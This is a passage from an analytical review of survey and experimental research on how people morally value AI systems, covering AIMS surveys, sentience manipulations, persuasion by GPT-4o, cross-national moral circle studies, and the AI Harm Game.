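People may understand "harm" differently depending on an AI's features. Kicking is an obvious way to harm a robot, while harming a program without a body might mean deleting it. The researchers asked 20 more people how they understood the word. Most took it broadly, as physical or psychological damage, and almost half said they had chosen beings with features that made them seem more human. These answers are reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out that some of the 15.9-point effect of a human-like body arises because harm is easier to picture when an AI has one.

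### Products with names

Ladak and colleagues used real products instead. Their study covered 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, and showed each one with its name, a picture and a two-sentence description. The participants matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity. Unlike choices between pairs, ratings of single entities can show how much people care in absolute terms.

Participants cared fairly little about the AI systems. Moral patiency was the average of their ratings of how wrong it would be to harm an entity and how much moral concern it deserves. On this measure, the systems scored from 18.4 out of 100 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 35.9 for the robot puppy Jennie. A rock scored 11.7 and an adult human 95.4, and all the AI systems scored below an ant. The four highest-scoring systems (Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and the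 self-driving Tesla) all have bodies. ChatGPT and two other chatbots came next, slightly ahead of Siri and Alexa.

Perceived feelings account for only part of this spread. The rock matched ChatGPT on pleasure and pain but not on moral patiency. Jennie scored 16.9 on experience and the Roomba 4.9, a difference of 12 points. In the researchers' model of the AI ratings, each extra point of experience goes with 0.43 more points of moral patiency, so this difference predicts a moral patiency gap of about 5 points, but the actual gap was 17.5. Agency can't explain the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency rating of all 14 systems. Jennie's puppy shape and job comforting people probably explain much of it, which would fit the effects of body and purpose in the conjoint experiment.

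No one in this study rated just "a robot", so it offers no direct comparison with the generic label. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom. In it, 156 American adults read cartoon stories about Drew, who was either a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Another character pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults rated the robot's capacity for feelings at 0.34, close to the toy bear's 0.29. They rated how much the treatment hurt the robot at 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the bear and 2.27 for the boy.

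As percentages of the scale, the robot Drew's ratings are about 11% for feelings and 25% for hurt. Both fall within the ranges for the named systems, which were 5 to 17 on experience and 18 to 36 on moral patiency. The comparison is crude, because being hurt is not the same as being wronged and the cartoon showed a humanoid, but it doesn't suggest that people who read "robot" imagine something far better or far worse than the products they know.

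The generic label is therefore passable for estimating averages. Guessing 27 for the moral patiency of all 14 systems would be wrong by at most 9 points. That is accurate enough to separate AI from animals, but it can't distinguish a vacuum cleaner from a companion.

On a coarser scale with only a few zones, systems that differ by 10 or 15 points out of 100 can easily end up in the same zone. For example, Ladak and colleagues note that people in a study by Rottman and colleagues put a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car all at the fringes of the moral circle.

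### Two people with the same low score

A low score has at least two explanations even when the target is perfectly clear. Consider two people who answer a question about moral concern for a robot on a scale from 0 to 100. The sceptic would give the robot's feelings the same weight as a human's but thinks there is only a 10% chance that it has any. The discounter is certain that it has feelings but gives them a tenth of the weight of human feelings. If each person's concern is the product of belief and weight,

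$$\text{concern} = 100 \times p \times w$$

where $p$ is the perceived probability that the robot feels and $w$ is the weight given to its feelings if it does, both report 10.

The sceptic and the discounter disagree about almost everything, including what would change their minds, and only the discounter shows substratism. Proof that the robot feels pain would raise the sceptic's concern to 100 but leave the discounter's at 10. An argument that feelings matter equally whatever a being is made of would raise the discounter's concern to 100 but would not change the sceptic's.

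Stating in the question that the robot is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pleasure and pain, should separate the two.

| | Belief ($p$) | Weight ($w$) | Concern at first | Concern if told it is sentient and convinced | Concern if told but not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Discounter | 100% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is the weak point because a sceptic who ignores the statement can't be told apart from a discounter. Researchers therefore also need to ask how much respondents believe the statement.

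The wording also can't measure how people regard present systems. The sceptic's 100 applies to a robot that feels. If the same person thinks there is a 1% chance that their phone's chatbot feels anything, their concern for it will be 1. Everyone could strongly agree that sentient AI deserves protection and still regard every AI system they use as an object. Items about future AI have a similar limitation.

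$p$ is also not always a probability. A person who rates a machine's capacity to feel at 40 out of 100 might mean that there is a 40% chance it has rich feelings, or that it certainly has faint ones. People also may not multiply at all. Some might ignore any chance below a threshold, and others might avoid cruelty even if they saw only a 1% chance that the machine could feel.

### What happened when people read that an AI was sentient

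*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Each participant read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room, while the non-sentient Corion felt nothing. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing maths, while the non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

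Experiment 1 varied autonomy, Experiment 2 varied sentience, and Experiments 3 and 4 combined the two in all four possible ways. Two scales measured moral consideration, one with six items about treatment, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect, and one with three items about fairness. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. The effects for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximated from the reported F statistics using $d \approx 2\sqrt{F/df}$, where $df$ is the error degrees of freedom.

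| Experiment | People | Autonomy: treatment | Autonomy: fairness | Sentience: treatment | Sentience: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | .44 | .33 | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | .24 | .26 |
| 3 | 741 | .22 | .14 | .41 | .26 |
| 4 | 1,451 | .24 | .18 | .28 | .24 |

Two of these 12 effects narrowly missed statistical significance: sentience on treatment in Experiment 2 (*p* = .054) and autonomy on fairness in Experiment 3 (*p* = .060). But all 12 are positive, and both capacities had a clear effect on both scales in the largest experiment.

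The researchers conclude that sentience matters more than autonomy. Across all outcomes, the average effect was .90 for sentience and .70 for autonomy, but those averages include ratings of Corion's mind, which naturally shifted a lot. The difference between sentience and autonomy is much smaller for moral consideration. Weighting the experiments by size gives average effects of .31 for sentience and .26 for autonomy on the treatment scale, and .25 and .18 on the fairness scale.

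In Experiment 4, moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither autonomy nor sentience, but it was no higher when Corion had both than when it had only one. This may be because people infer one capacity from the other. In Experiment 1, where the text didn't mention feelings, participants who read about an autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher out of 100 than those who read about a dependent one. Some of the apparent effect of autonomy may therefore be an effect of perceived sentience. Autonomy had smaller effects in Experiments 3 and 4, which specified whether Corion could feel. That fits this explanation, but Experiment 1 was small enough that chance could have inflated its estimate of autonomy's effect.

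In Experiment 2, the description raised Corion's perceived sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100, nearly three standard deviations, but raised moral consideration by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. This difference may not mean that most people are discounters, because the sentience questions were about Corion, while the moral questions were about "robots/AIs" in general. A participant could think it appalling to make a sentient Corion work overtime and still see no reason to change their view of robot vacuum cleaners. The experiments show that a fact about one AI affects moral consideration of the whole category, but not how much it affects moral concern for that AI. Measuring that would take an item such as "It would be wrong to harm Corion".

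The average of 69 also means that many participants didn't fully accept what they read, even about an imaginary machine. In a pilot study, 100 people associated the word "sentient" mainly with feelings, but also with self-awareness, free will, human-like intelligence and being alive. A discounter who respects free will might therefore give "sentient AI" a higher score, and a researcher could mistake them for a sceptic.

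### Digital humans and chimpanzees

A study that Carter Allen posted on a forum in July 2024 comes closer to separating people's beliefs about a target from the moral weight they give it, because it measured both for the same target. The researchers asked 400 Americans about chimpanzees and "digital humans", future computer simulations of whole human bodies and brains. They told participants that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans, and that chimpanzees have that capacity too.

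Many participants doubted that the digital humans were sentient. On a scale where a typical human was set at 100, the average rating for capacity to suffer was 53.7 for a digital human and 87.3 for a chimpanzee. The ratings for how bad it would be to harm them were 44.4 and 83.9. Allen's team concluded that doubts about sentience, more than pure substratism, explain why people care so much less about digital humans.

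How much these doubts explain depends on the calculation. Dividing each target's harm rating by its suffering rating gives a rough weight of .96 for chimpanzees (83.9 / 87.3) and .83 for digital humans (44.4 / 53.7). If people had given digital humans the same weight as chimpanzees, their harm rating would have been about 52 (.96 × 53.7) instead of 44. On this calculation, doubts about suffering explain about 32 of the 39.5 points between the two targets, and the lower weight explains the other 7.

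In the team's own regression, holding the target constant, each extra point of perceived suffering went with 0.65 more points of harm, and each extra point of perceived intelligence with 0.12 more. The chimpanzees' lead of 33.6 points on suffering therefore predicts a lead of about 22 on harm, and the digital humans' lead of 19.4 points on intelligence reduces that to about 20. That leaves another 20 points, roughly half the gap, for other causes, including substratism. Random error in the suffering ratings would make 0.65 too low, so doubt about suffering probably explains more than half the gap. Doubt clearly matters a lot, but these numbers don't rule out that people also give digital humans substantially less moral weight for being digital.

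Ladak and colleagues also found a discount for AI. In a model covering all 26 entities, an AI rated 20 for both agency and experience would get about 30 points of moral patiency, and a non-AI entity with the same ratings would get about 44. However, the non-AI entities included a river, which people rated high on moral patiency even though they thought it had almost no mind. People value rivers for reasons other than having a mind, and this would make AI seem undervalued by comparison even if nobody valued it less because of what it is made of.

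### Differences due to the judge, the target and the pairing

Changing the AI reveals only some of the variation in answers, because people differ as well. Psychologists separate the sources with a model such as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s concern for entity $j$. The average over everyone and everything is $\mu$. A person who gives high ratings to every entity has a high $a_i$, and an entity that everyone rates highly has a high $b_j$. The term $c_{ij}$ is for the pairing, such as one person's special fondness for robot dogs, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. With just one rating per pair, nobody can tell $c_{ij}$ from $e_{ij}$, so a researcher needs several items or repeated ratings.

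Jaeger and Wilks used this kind of analysis to find that the pairing of judge and target matters as much as the judge or the target. In one example, Reinecke and colleagues told the stories about Drew to adults and to 116 children aged 4 to 13. The table shows how much each group thought the mistreatment hurt Drew, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
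| Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Difference | 0.51 | 1.64 | 1.18 |

The difference between the two groups is three times as large for the robot as for the boy, which suggests that children are not simply more generous judges. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since the children's rating of the boy was already near the maximum, but that can't explain why the difference is larger for the robot than for the bear. A survey only about people would badly underestimate how much the two groups disagree about robots.

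The share of variance due to the target depends on which targets are on the list. Average ratings differ enormously among toddlers, plates and chatbots, but much less between chatbots and vacuum cleaners. If people's ratings of any one AI system had a standard deviation of 25 points, and the averages of the 14 systems were spread evenly between 18 and 36, differences between systems would make up only about 4% of the variance in the AI ratings. The 25 is an assumption, but any plausible figure gives a small share. So ratings of AI systems probably depend far more on who answers than on which system the question names.

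The conjoint experiment's effects are averages over people, so they can hide opposite reactions. The 10.6-point effect of high autonomy could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards autonomous machines, or that a majority leans strongly towards them while a frightened minority leans the other way. A designer trying to predict the public's response would get the same number in both cases, and that number does little to help a psychologist interpret one person's score.

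### Changing people's minds in four messages

If a short conversation can change someone's moral concern for AI, a score from one day may poorly predict their score the next. In Allen's study, participants gave their first ratings and then exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It argued to some participants that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the others. Participants could object or ask questions, and could revise their ratings afterward.

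Average concern for digital humans rose from 44.4 to 56.9 among those who had discussed them. Concern for chimpanzees rose only from 83.9 to 87.6 among those who had discussed chimpanzees, perhaps because it had little room to rise. The researchers estimated the effects by comparing each group's change with the change in the group that had discussed the other target. The effect on concern was .59 standard deviations for digital humans and .36 for chimpanzees.

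Participants' ratings of the digital humans' capacity to suffer also rose by 10 points. At the regression slope of 0.65, that would account for 6.5 of the 12.5 points of added concern. The rest could come from a change in moral weight or from politeness. Right after a machine had tried to persuade them over four messages, participants saw their earlier answers again and were told to change them if their view had changed. Many must have guessed which change the researchers hoped to see. Comparing the two groups doesn't remove this problem, because each group had a reason to revise only its ratings of the target it had discussed.

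The result still casts doubt on treating these scores as measures of a settled attitude. Few participants are likely to have had a firm opinion about simulated people before the survey, so many may have formed one as they answered. Opinions about familiar products could be harder to change. The researchers planned to survey the same people again about a month later, which would help to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary one.

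Exposing people to an AI without giving them an argument has had less effect. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested the philosophical idea that machines gain moral standing through their relations with people. In two experiments, with 140 and 263 participants, people looked at pictures made by an AI system. The larger experiment also varied how highly the pictures were valued. Neither experiment found a significant effect on the system's perceived moral standing. Looking at a few pictures is a very limited relationship with an AI, so the results are weak evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot every night.

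The smaller experiment did find an effect in the other direction. Participants who first answered questions about the AI system's mind judged its art less favourably. Lima and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to what the system lacks. Similarly, questionnaire items about whether a chatbot feels hunger or fear might lower scores on the items that follow about how people should treat it.

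## Surveys across countries and years

Four messages from a language model changed how much Allen's participants cared about digital humans, so several years of news about AI could plausibly change a whole country's answers. Small online samples are poorly suited to measuring such a change, because the volunteers on a recruitment website may differ from the rest of the population and a different mix of them takes part each time. For a population survey, researchers recruit a sample that matches the census, and they can ask a new sample the same questions in later years.

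Such surveys are also larger, so their percentages are more precise. For a percentage near 50, the margin of error is about 6 points with the 283 people in Pauketat and Anthis's study and about 3 points with 1,200 people. But a question may still work differently in different groups or years, even if the sample is large and matches the census, so comparisons also need measurement invariance.

### The first AIMS survey

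*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reported the first wave of AIMS, which surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021. The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers had published their predictions in advance, and overall the public showed more moral consideration of sentient AI than predicted.

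Agreement depended heavily on the statement. Of those who gave an opinion, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. Most Americans thought that AI should be subservient to humans. These answers are compatible, since people can believe that a servant deserves respect, but each alone would give a very different impression of public opinion.

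The researchers averaged related items into indices. The treatment index has six items on how people treat sentient AI, and the index of support and activism has nine items. Another index covers moral concern for 11 kinds of AI, including personal assistants and exact digital copies of human brains.

The researchers left people who chose "No opinion" out of the percentages but gave them a 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, in the indices. Suppose that 100 people respond to a statement that favours AI, and 45 agree (6 points), 15 disagree (2 points) and 40 have no opinion. Agreement among those with an opinion is 75%, and the average score for all 100 is 4.6. A few years later, half of the undecided have formed opinions in the same proportions, so 60 agree, 20 disagree and 20 have no opinion. Agreement is still 75%, but the average has risen to 4.8, although nobody who already had an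 opinion has become more sympathetic to AI. Many undecided people may have formed opinions in a similar way once ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

In AIMS, differences between the 11 kinds of AI accounted for about 5% of the variance in moral concern, close to the earlier estimate of only about 4% for people's ratings of AI systems. As expected, the share was larger when the targets varied more. When the same people judged sentient AIs, animals and the environment, differences between the three accounted for 24% of the variance in answers about the moral circle and 34% in answers about whether their welfare is an important social issue. Sentient AIs received less moral consideration than animals or the environment.

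### Later waves and a second sample

The Sentience Institute surveyed Americans twice in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the main wave, the first since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The institute also ran a one-time supplement on AI safety and large language models from May to July, with 1,099 adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2021 and 2023 surveys together, with 3,500 respondents, and found that moral concern for AI, the perception of mind in AI and the sense of threat from AI had all risen. The institute ran further waves in late 2024 and in 2025.

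Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Chance could easily produce a 4-point difference in samples of this size, but probably not an 8-point one. But the rise is poor evidence of growing moral consideration. In 2021, caution about developing sentient AI was correlated with seeing AI as threatening, but not with moral consideration of sentient AI. Most supporters of a ban were probably thinking of humans, although a person could also support one to spare machines from suffering.

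The figure for 2023 is also uncertain, because Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues give 69% for that year. The higher number may come from the supplement, where questions about AI risks could have made respondents cautious. The two figures for 2023 differ by almost as much as the total rise over three years.

In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also tested whether a cheaper sample would be good enough. They gave the survey to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos, a polling company, and to 1,510 people on Prolific, using that website's "Representative Sample" option. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. In the Prolific sample, 57% supported the ban, 9 points fewer than in the Ipsos sample. The table shows the six indices they compared, with the gaps in standard deviations approximated from the reported *t* statistics.

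| Index | Ipsos | Prolific | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 45.61 | 40.62 | .22 |
| Moral concern for kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | .45 |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | .14 |
| Support and activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | .16 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | .17 |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | .17 |

The gap in moral concern is about as large as the largest effect of Corion's autonomy or sentience on moral consideration in the experiments. Adjusting the Prolific sample to match the population would hardly reduce it, because demographic differences, including experience with AI, explained only 4% of the gap. On the treatment index, Prolific users scored lower than the Ipsos sample, even though their more liberal views and greater exposure to AI should have given them higher scores.

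The Ipsos sample scored higher on everything in the table, including caution and threat, so greater sympathy for AI can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps people on general survey panels are more likely than Prolific users to agree with statements and choose high numbers. If so, the Ipsos averages may be too high, even though the sample matches the population better. The ranking of people within each sample could still be sound, and so could the results of Prolific experiments that compare randomly assigned groups.

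### Changed concern or a changed idea of AI

The rise in moral concern between 2021 and 2023 could mean that people came to care more about the same machines, or only that they began to picture different ones.

In 2021, people's idea of AI seems to have come largely from what they read and watched. Pauketat and colleagues found that owning an AI or robotic device did not significantly predict moral consideration, while exposure to stories, news and articles about AI predicted five of the six moral consideration indices. This exposure may not be the cause, since people who already care about AI may seek out such material. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, many Americans were still answering about machines they knew second-hand. In that year's Ipsos sample, only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the listed experiences, which included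 talking about AI with a friend.

A simple model shows what this can do to a score. Let a person's answer to an item in year $t$ be

$$y_t = \tau_t + \lambda\,\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the person's moral consideration of AI, $\lambda$ is the item's loading and $\tau_t$ is its intercept. Take an item on whether "robots/AIs" deserve respect, and a person whose moral consideration is average in both years, so that $\eta_t = 0$. In 2021 they picture a film robot that might turn on its owner, and they answer 4. In 2026 they picture the chatbot that helps them write letters, take "respect" to mean politeness, and answer 5. The intercept has risen by a point, but their moral consideration hasn't changed.

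If this happens to only one of the six items in an index, the average rises by a sixth of a point. A test of scalar invariance can detect the problem because answers to the other five items haven't changed. But if all six items mention "robots/AIs", the new picture may raise all the answers. If the items have equal loadings and each answer rises by a point, the data would look exactly as they would if moral consideration itself had risen. The index would pass the test, which finds items that change unevenly, even though people had replaced one target with another.

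Researchers could ask respondents what they pictured as "robots/AIs", or repeat a question about a machine that has barely changed, such as a basic robot vacuum cleaner. If concern for "robots/AIs" rose and concern for the vacuum cleaner didn't, the more likely explanation would be that people's idea of AI had changed. Pauketat and colleagues compared their 2024 samples using significance tests on single items and regressions on averaged indices, neither of which checks invariance. They advise caution about the trends from 2021 to 2024.

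Moral concern probably rose at least partly because Americans began to picture more capable machines. Perceived mind and perceived threat rose too, and greater kindness alone wouldn't make AI seem more threatening. It is much harder to tell whether Americans also came to care more about any given machine.

### Protections for an AI that has experiences

Asking people to assume that an AI has an inner life removes some of this ambiguity. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put such questions in May 2024 to 825 American adults, recruited as a nationally representative sample, and to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The questionnaire described subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain.

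Respondents said what an AI should be entitled to if they were confident that it had subjective experience. More people agreed than disagreed that it should be respected, protected by the law and cared for like a pet. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for "computing rights" such as maintenance and access to energy. Strong majorities thought it should have responsibilities, including honesty and accountability for its actions. This resembles the working-horse view of robots, except that respondents also expected the AI to be honest.

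Both groups were divided on whether the welfare of such an AI should be protected for its own sake. Of all these items, this one comes closest to measuring whether people see the AI as a moral patient. A person can support legal protection because the AI belongs to somebody, or because cruelty makes people callous, but neither reason would justify agreeing with this item. Support for protecting such AI was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses. Since forests and rivers don't have feelings either, doubt about whether the AI has feelings can't fully explain its low ranking.

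The AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts but differed more on policy.

| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 (median) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 (median) | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 (median) | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that AI never will (median) | 25% | 10% |
| Confidence needed to grant some moral consideration (median) | 67% | 65% |
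| AI with experience should have computing rights | 49% | 35% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should begin safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous than AI without experience | 59% | 46% |

The confidence people said they would need was far higher than the chance they gave existing systems of having experiences. Taken literally, their answers imply that a typical respondent would give no moral consideration to the AI of 2024, despite seeing a small chance that it had experiences. This fits a threshold better than the model that multiplies belief by moral weight, in which a 5% chance would still justify some concern. But people may not apply the threshold they state. Someone who says they need 67% confidence might still object when a stranger torments a chatbot.

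The two groups also disagreed about which tasks require experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most AI researchers thought none of the capabilities on the list required it. As AI systems take on such work, the public may conclude that these systems have feelings, and average moral concern for them could rise without any change in how much people value feelings.

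A comparison with AIMS shows how much the wording of a policy question matters. In 2024, 66% of AIMS's Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey a few months earlier, only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. Some of the gap arises because AIMS offered no neutral answer and left "No opinion" out of its percentages. But even among people who agreed or disagreed in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, only 31 / (31 + 41), or 43%, supported a ban. The remaining 23-point difference may reflect the different terms, the mention of government or the different samples.

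Dreksler and colleagues cite Ladak and Caviola (2025) among the surveys in which people doubted that current AI systems have subjective experience but did not rule it out for the future. The strength of this scepticism depends on who answers. According to Pauketat and colleagues, research on scepticism about digital sentience has used Prolific samples, and their own Prolific sample was unusually sceptical. In the Prolific sample, 64% said that sentient AI did not yet exist and 25% weren't sure, compared with 45% and 38% in the Ipsos sample. Someone who sees a 5% chance that sentient AI already exists could reasonably answer "no" or "not sure", so people with the same belief may have answered differently.

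### Moral hierarchies among students in 41 groups

Most comparisons of moral circles between countries have left out machines. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* of university students from 41 cultural groups. The students sorted the 30 entities of the MES, which include no robot or AI. The groups largely agreed on the order, with family and friends at the top and violent criminals at the bottom. They disagreed most about distant humans and nature. Only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests.

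Total scores don't show this disagreement. For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the MES to 6,665 students at 41 universities, in countries including Japan, Nigeria, Peru and Ukraine. The two studies may share data, in which case they aren't independent evidence. The average total was 45.93, with a standard deviation of 13.20, and country explained only about 4.0% of the variance. Country averages therefore had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points (√.04 × 13.20). Crimston and colleagues had found a difference of almost 10 points between two American samples from the same website, so a gap of a few points between two countries need not reflect culture.

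Law and colleagues found that national characteristics explained a little more of the variance, 5% to 7%, in the moral worth people gave to nature and to human out-groups. Most of the variation was still within countries. Even an accurate average for Japan or the United States would therefore be a poor guide to one person's view.

Relying on students may also make countries look more alike than they are. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, reports on a study of 95 countries in which higher education, but not wealth, was associated with greater cultural similarity to the West. The students' agreement about the moral hierarchy may partly reflect what universities have in common, and non-students in the same 41 groups, such as farmers, might disagree more.

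How a group ranks entities is easier to compare across countries than its average score. If students in one country are reluctant to place anything in the inner circle, their total score falls but their ranking stays the same. Rankings can still mislead if an entry means different things in different countries. For example, "political opponent" may mean a neighbour who supports another party in one country and someone the government calls a traitor in another. Comparing averages requires stronger conditions, including scalar invariance. Kirkland and colleagues report the details of their invariance tests in a supplement, and the validity of their comparison of country averages depends on those results.

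In all four studies in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Chinese participants showed the most concern for family and close friends, then for in-groups and respected people, then for stigmatised groups and foreigners, and the least for people such as murderers. The four-factor grouping of these targets was less consistent, fitting acceptably in only two of the three studies that retested it. The researchers call the structure "broadly replicable, rather than perfectly invariant". Since the fit varied between samples from one country, it can't be assumed to hold across 41 groups.

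None of these moral circle results can test the popular idea that Japanese people give robots more moral consideration than Westerners do. The MCRS, which began as a Japanese scale, is more relevant because its items are about robots, but a higher Japanese average on it would not be enough to confirm the idea. For example, people in both countries might care very little about robots, but Americans might answer 1 on a seven-point scale while Japanese respondents avoid extreme answers and choose 3. The Japanese sample would then seem to care more. A researcher could check for this by also asking both samples about a rock and a toddler. If the Japanese respondents rated the rock higher and the toddler lower than the Americans did, the difference for robots would probably be due to how they use the scale.

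## Behaviour towards working AI systems

A scale could work the same way in Japan and the United States and still fail to predict how people in either country treat a chatbot. Long before chatbots existed, attitude questionnaires so often failed to predict what people did that some psychologists doubted whether attitudes were much use for predicting behaviour at all.

### Matching the attitude to the act

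Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that an attitude should predict an act best when the two correspond in target, action, context and time. In the studies they reviewed, the relation was strong only when at least the target and the action corresponded closely. Ajzen (1993) called this the principle of compatibility and wrote that a broad attitude should predict a broad pattern of behaviour, and a narrow attitude a particular act.

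Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* illustrates the principle with data from 1979. Women's use of the contraceptive pill was unrelated to their general attitudes towards birth control, but it correlated with their attitudes towards the pill and towards taking it. This makes sense because a woman who strongly favours birth control may use another method.

Now take someone who has given "robots" a score for moral concern and who later insults a phone company's chatbot.

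| Element | The score | The act |
|---|---|---|
| Target | robots in general | one company's chatbot |
| Action | giving moral concern | typing insults |
| Context | a calm survey with nothing at stake | at home, after the third wrong bill |
| Time | no particular time | Tuesday night |

None of the four elements match. The person may have pictured a humanoid robot when answering, and may think insults are rude but harmless. Even a perfectly accurate measure of their concern for robots would poorly predict what they typed that night, so a weak correlation between the two would not show that the scale is invalid.

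A general score should do better at predicting many acts added together, because the accidents of particular occasions partly cancel out. If the score correlates $r$ with each act, and the acts correlate $c$ with one another on average, its correlation with the sum of $k$ acts is

$$R = r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

provided that the acts vary about equally. Suppose that a score for moral consideration of AI correlates only .15 with any one act, such as thanking a chatbot or freeing a stuck delivery robot, and that the acts correlate .10 with one another. The score would then correlate about .34 with a record of 10 acts and .39 with a record of 20. A researcher who observed only one act would probably dismiss a scale that was moderately good at predicting how people generally behave.

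Researchers can also use the principle to excuse a scale that fails to predict behaviour, because any act differs from a questionnaire in some way and they can always blame the mismatch. The best protection is to name the acts the scale should predict before collecting the data.

Making the items more specific also has a drawback. "I would not insult my phone company's chatbot over a wrong bill" would probably predict insults quite well, but it is close to a forecast of the act and doesn't show whether the person thinks the chatbot matters or just dislikes swearing. The MCRS's link with people's intentions to help has the same weakness.

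Most of the evidence for the broader scales concerns targets other than AI. The MES predicted volunteering, but the volunteering was not for machines, and the donations that Pauketat and Anthis collected went largely to animal and nature charities. To test a scale of moral consideration for AI, researchers need to measure an act that seems to benefit or harm an AI.

### The AI Harm Game

*Moral Concern for AI* describes the AI Harm Game, in which 498 American participants interacted with GPT-4o over three rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to harm the AI for a small cash bonus. GPT-4o vividly simulated suffering if they did and expressed gratitude if they refrained.

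Anyone who cared only about money would have harmed the AI three times. Participants harmed it 1.4 times on average, giving up slightly more than half of the available bonuses, even though they were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer. They became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on.

Women and older participants were more reluctant to harm the AI, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. The abstract of *Moral Concern for AI* does not list a moral consideration score among the predictors, so it gives no evidence on whether the scales predict how people treat a chatbot.

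The predictors it does mention are hard to interpret. Selfish people would probably take the bonus whatever happened to the AI, because they want the money. The link with psychopathy is a little more informative if it reflects indifference to suffering, but people can be indifferent to a display of suffering without any view on whether an AI is a moral patient.

How well any score could predict the choices depends on how much participants differed in their tendency to harm the AI. The average of 1.4 harmful choices over three rounds could arise if 47% of participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, in which case a good scale might predict who did what. It could also arise if every participant had the same 47% chance of harming the AI in each round. Totals would still range from 0 to 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.86, but all of that variation would be due to chance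 and no scale could predict it. The decline over the rounds rules out the first possibility, and the links with selfishness and psychopathy rule out the second. The truth is somewhere in between, and a total over three rounds is probably a fairly noisy measure of a person's tendency to harm the AI.

The sample of 498 people was large enough for a useful test, with about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .13. Ideally, participants would complete a general scale and a few items about GPT-4o at least a week before the game. If they answered just before playing, some would turn down the money to be consistent with their answers. Participants who had just taken the money might understate their concern to justify taking it.

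### Why people hold back

A refusal may reflect concern for the AI even if the participant doubts that it can suffer, because a small chance of suffering can outweigh a small bonus. If the bonus were 10 cents and a person saw a 5% chance that GPT-4o would really suffer, refusing would make sense for anyone who would pay at least $2 to prevent that suffering (0.10 / 0.05).

This restraint would be surprising, because people told Dreksler and colleagues that they would need to be very confident before granting an AI any moral consideration. People who applied that threshold would have taken the money every time, unless something else stopped them.

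Other motives could also explain the choice. Vivid suffering is unpleasant to witness, and people may pay to avoid it as they might leave the room during a gruesome film. Some may not want to see themselves as someone who hurts something for a little money. Others may guess that the researchers are studying cruelty and want to make a good impression. The gratitude may also have had an effect, since being thanked is pleasant. A version in which GPT-4o merely acknowledged the choice would show how much the thanks mattered.

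The decline over the rounds fits most of these explanations. People who had seen the suffering once may have been moved by it or not wanted to see it again. Some may have pressed the button at first out of curiosity, and if so, the average of 1.4 overstates how willing people were to harm the AI for money.

Four changes to the game would help separate the explanations. The table shows what should happen to the number of refusals under each one.

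| Change to the game | Concern for the AI | Discomfort at the display | Self-image | Pleasing the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recording replaces the AI | fall | stay | probably fall | probably fall |
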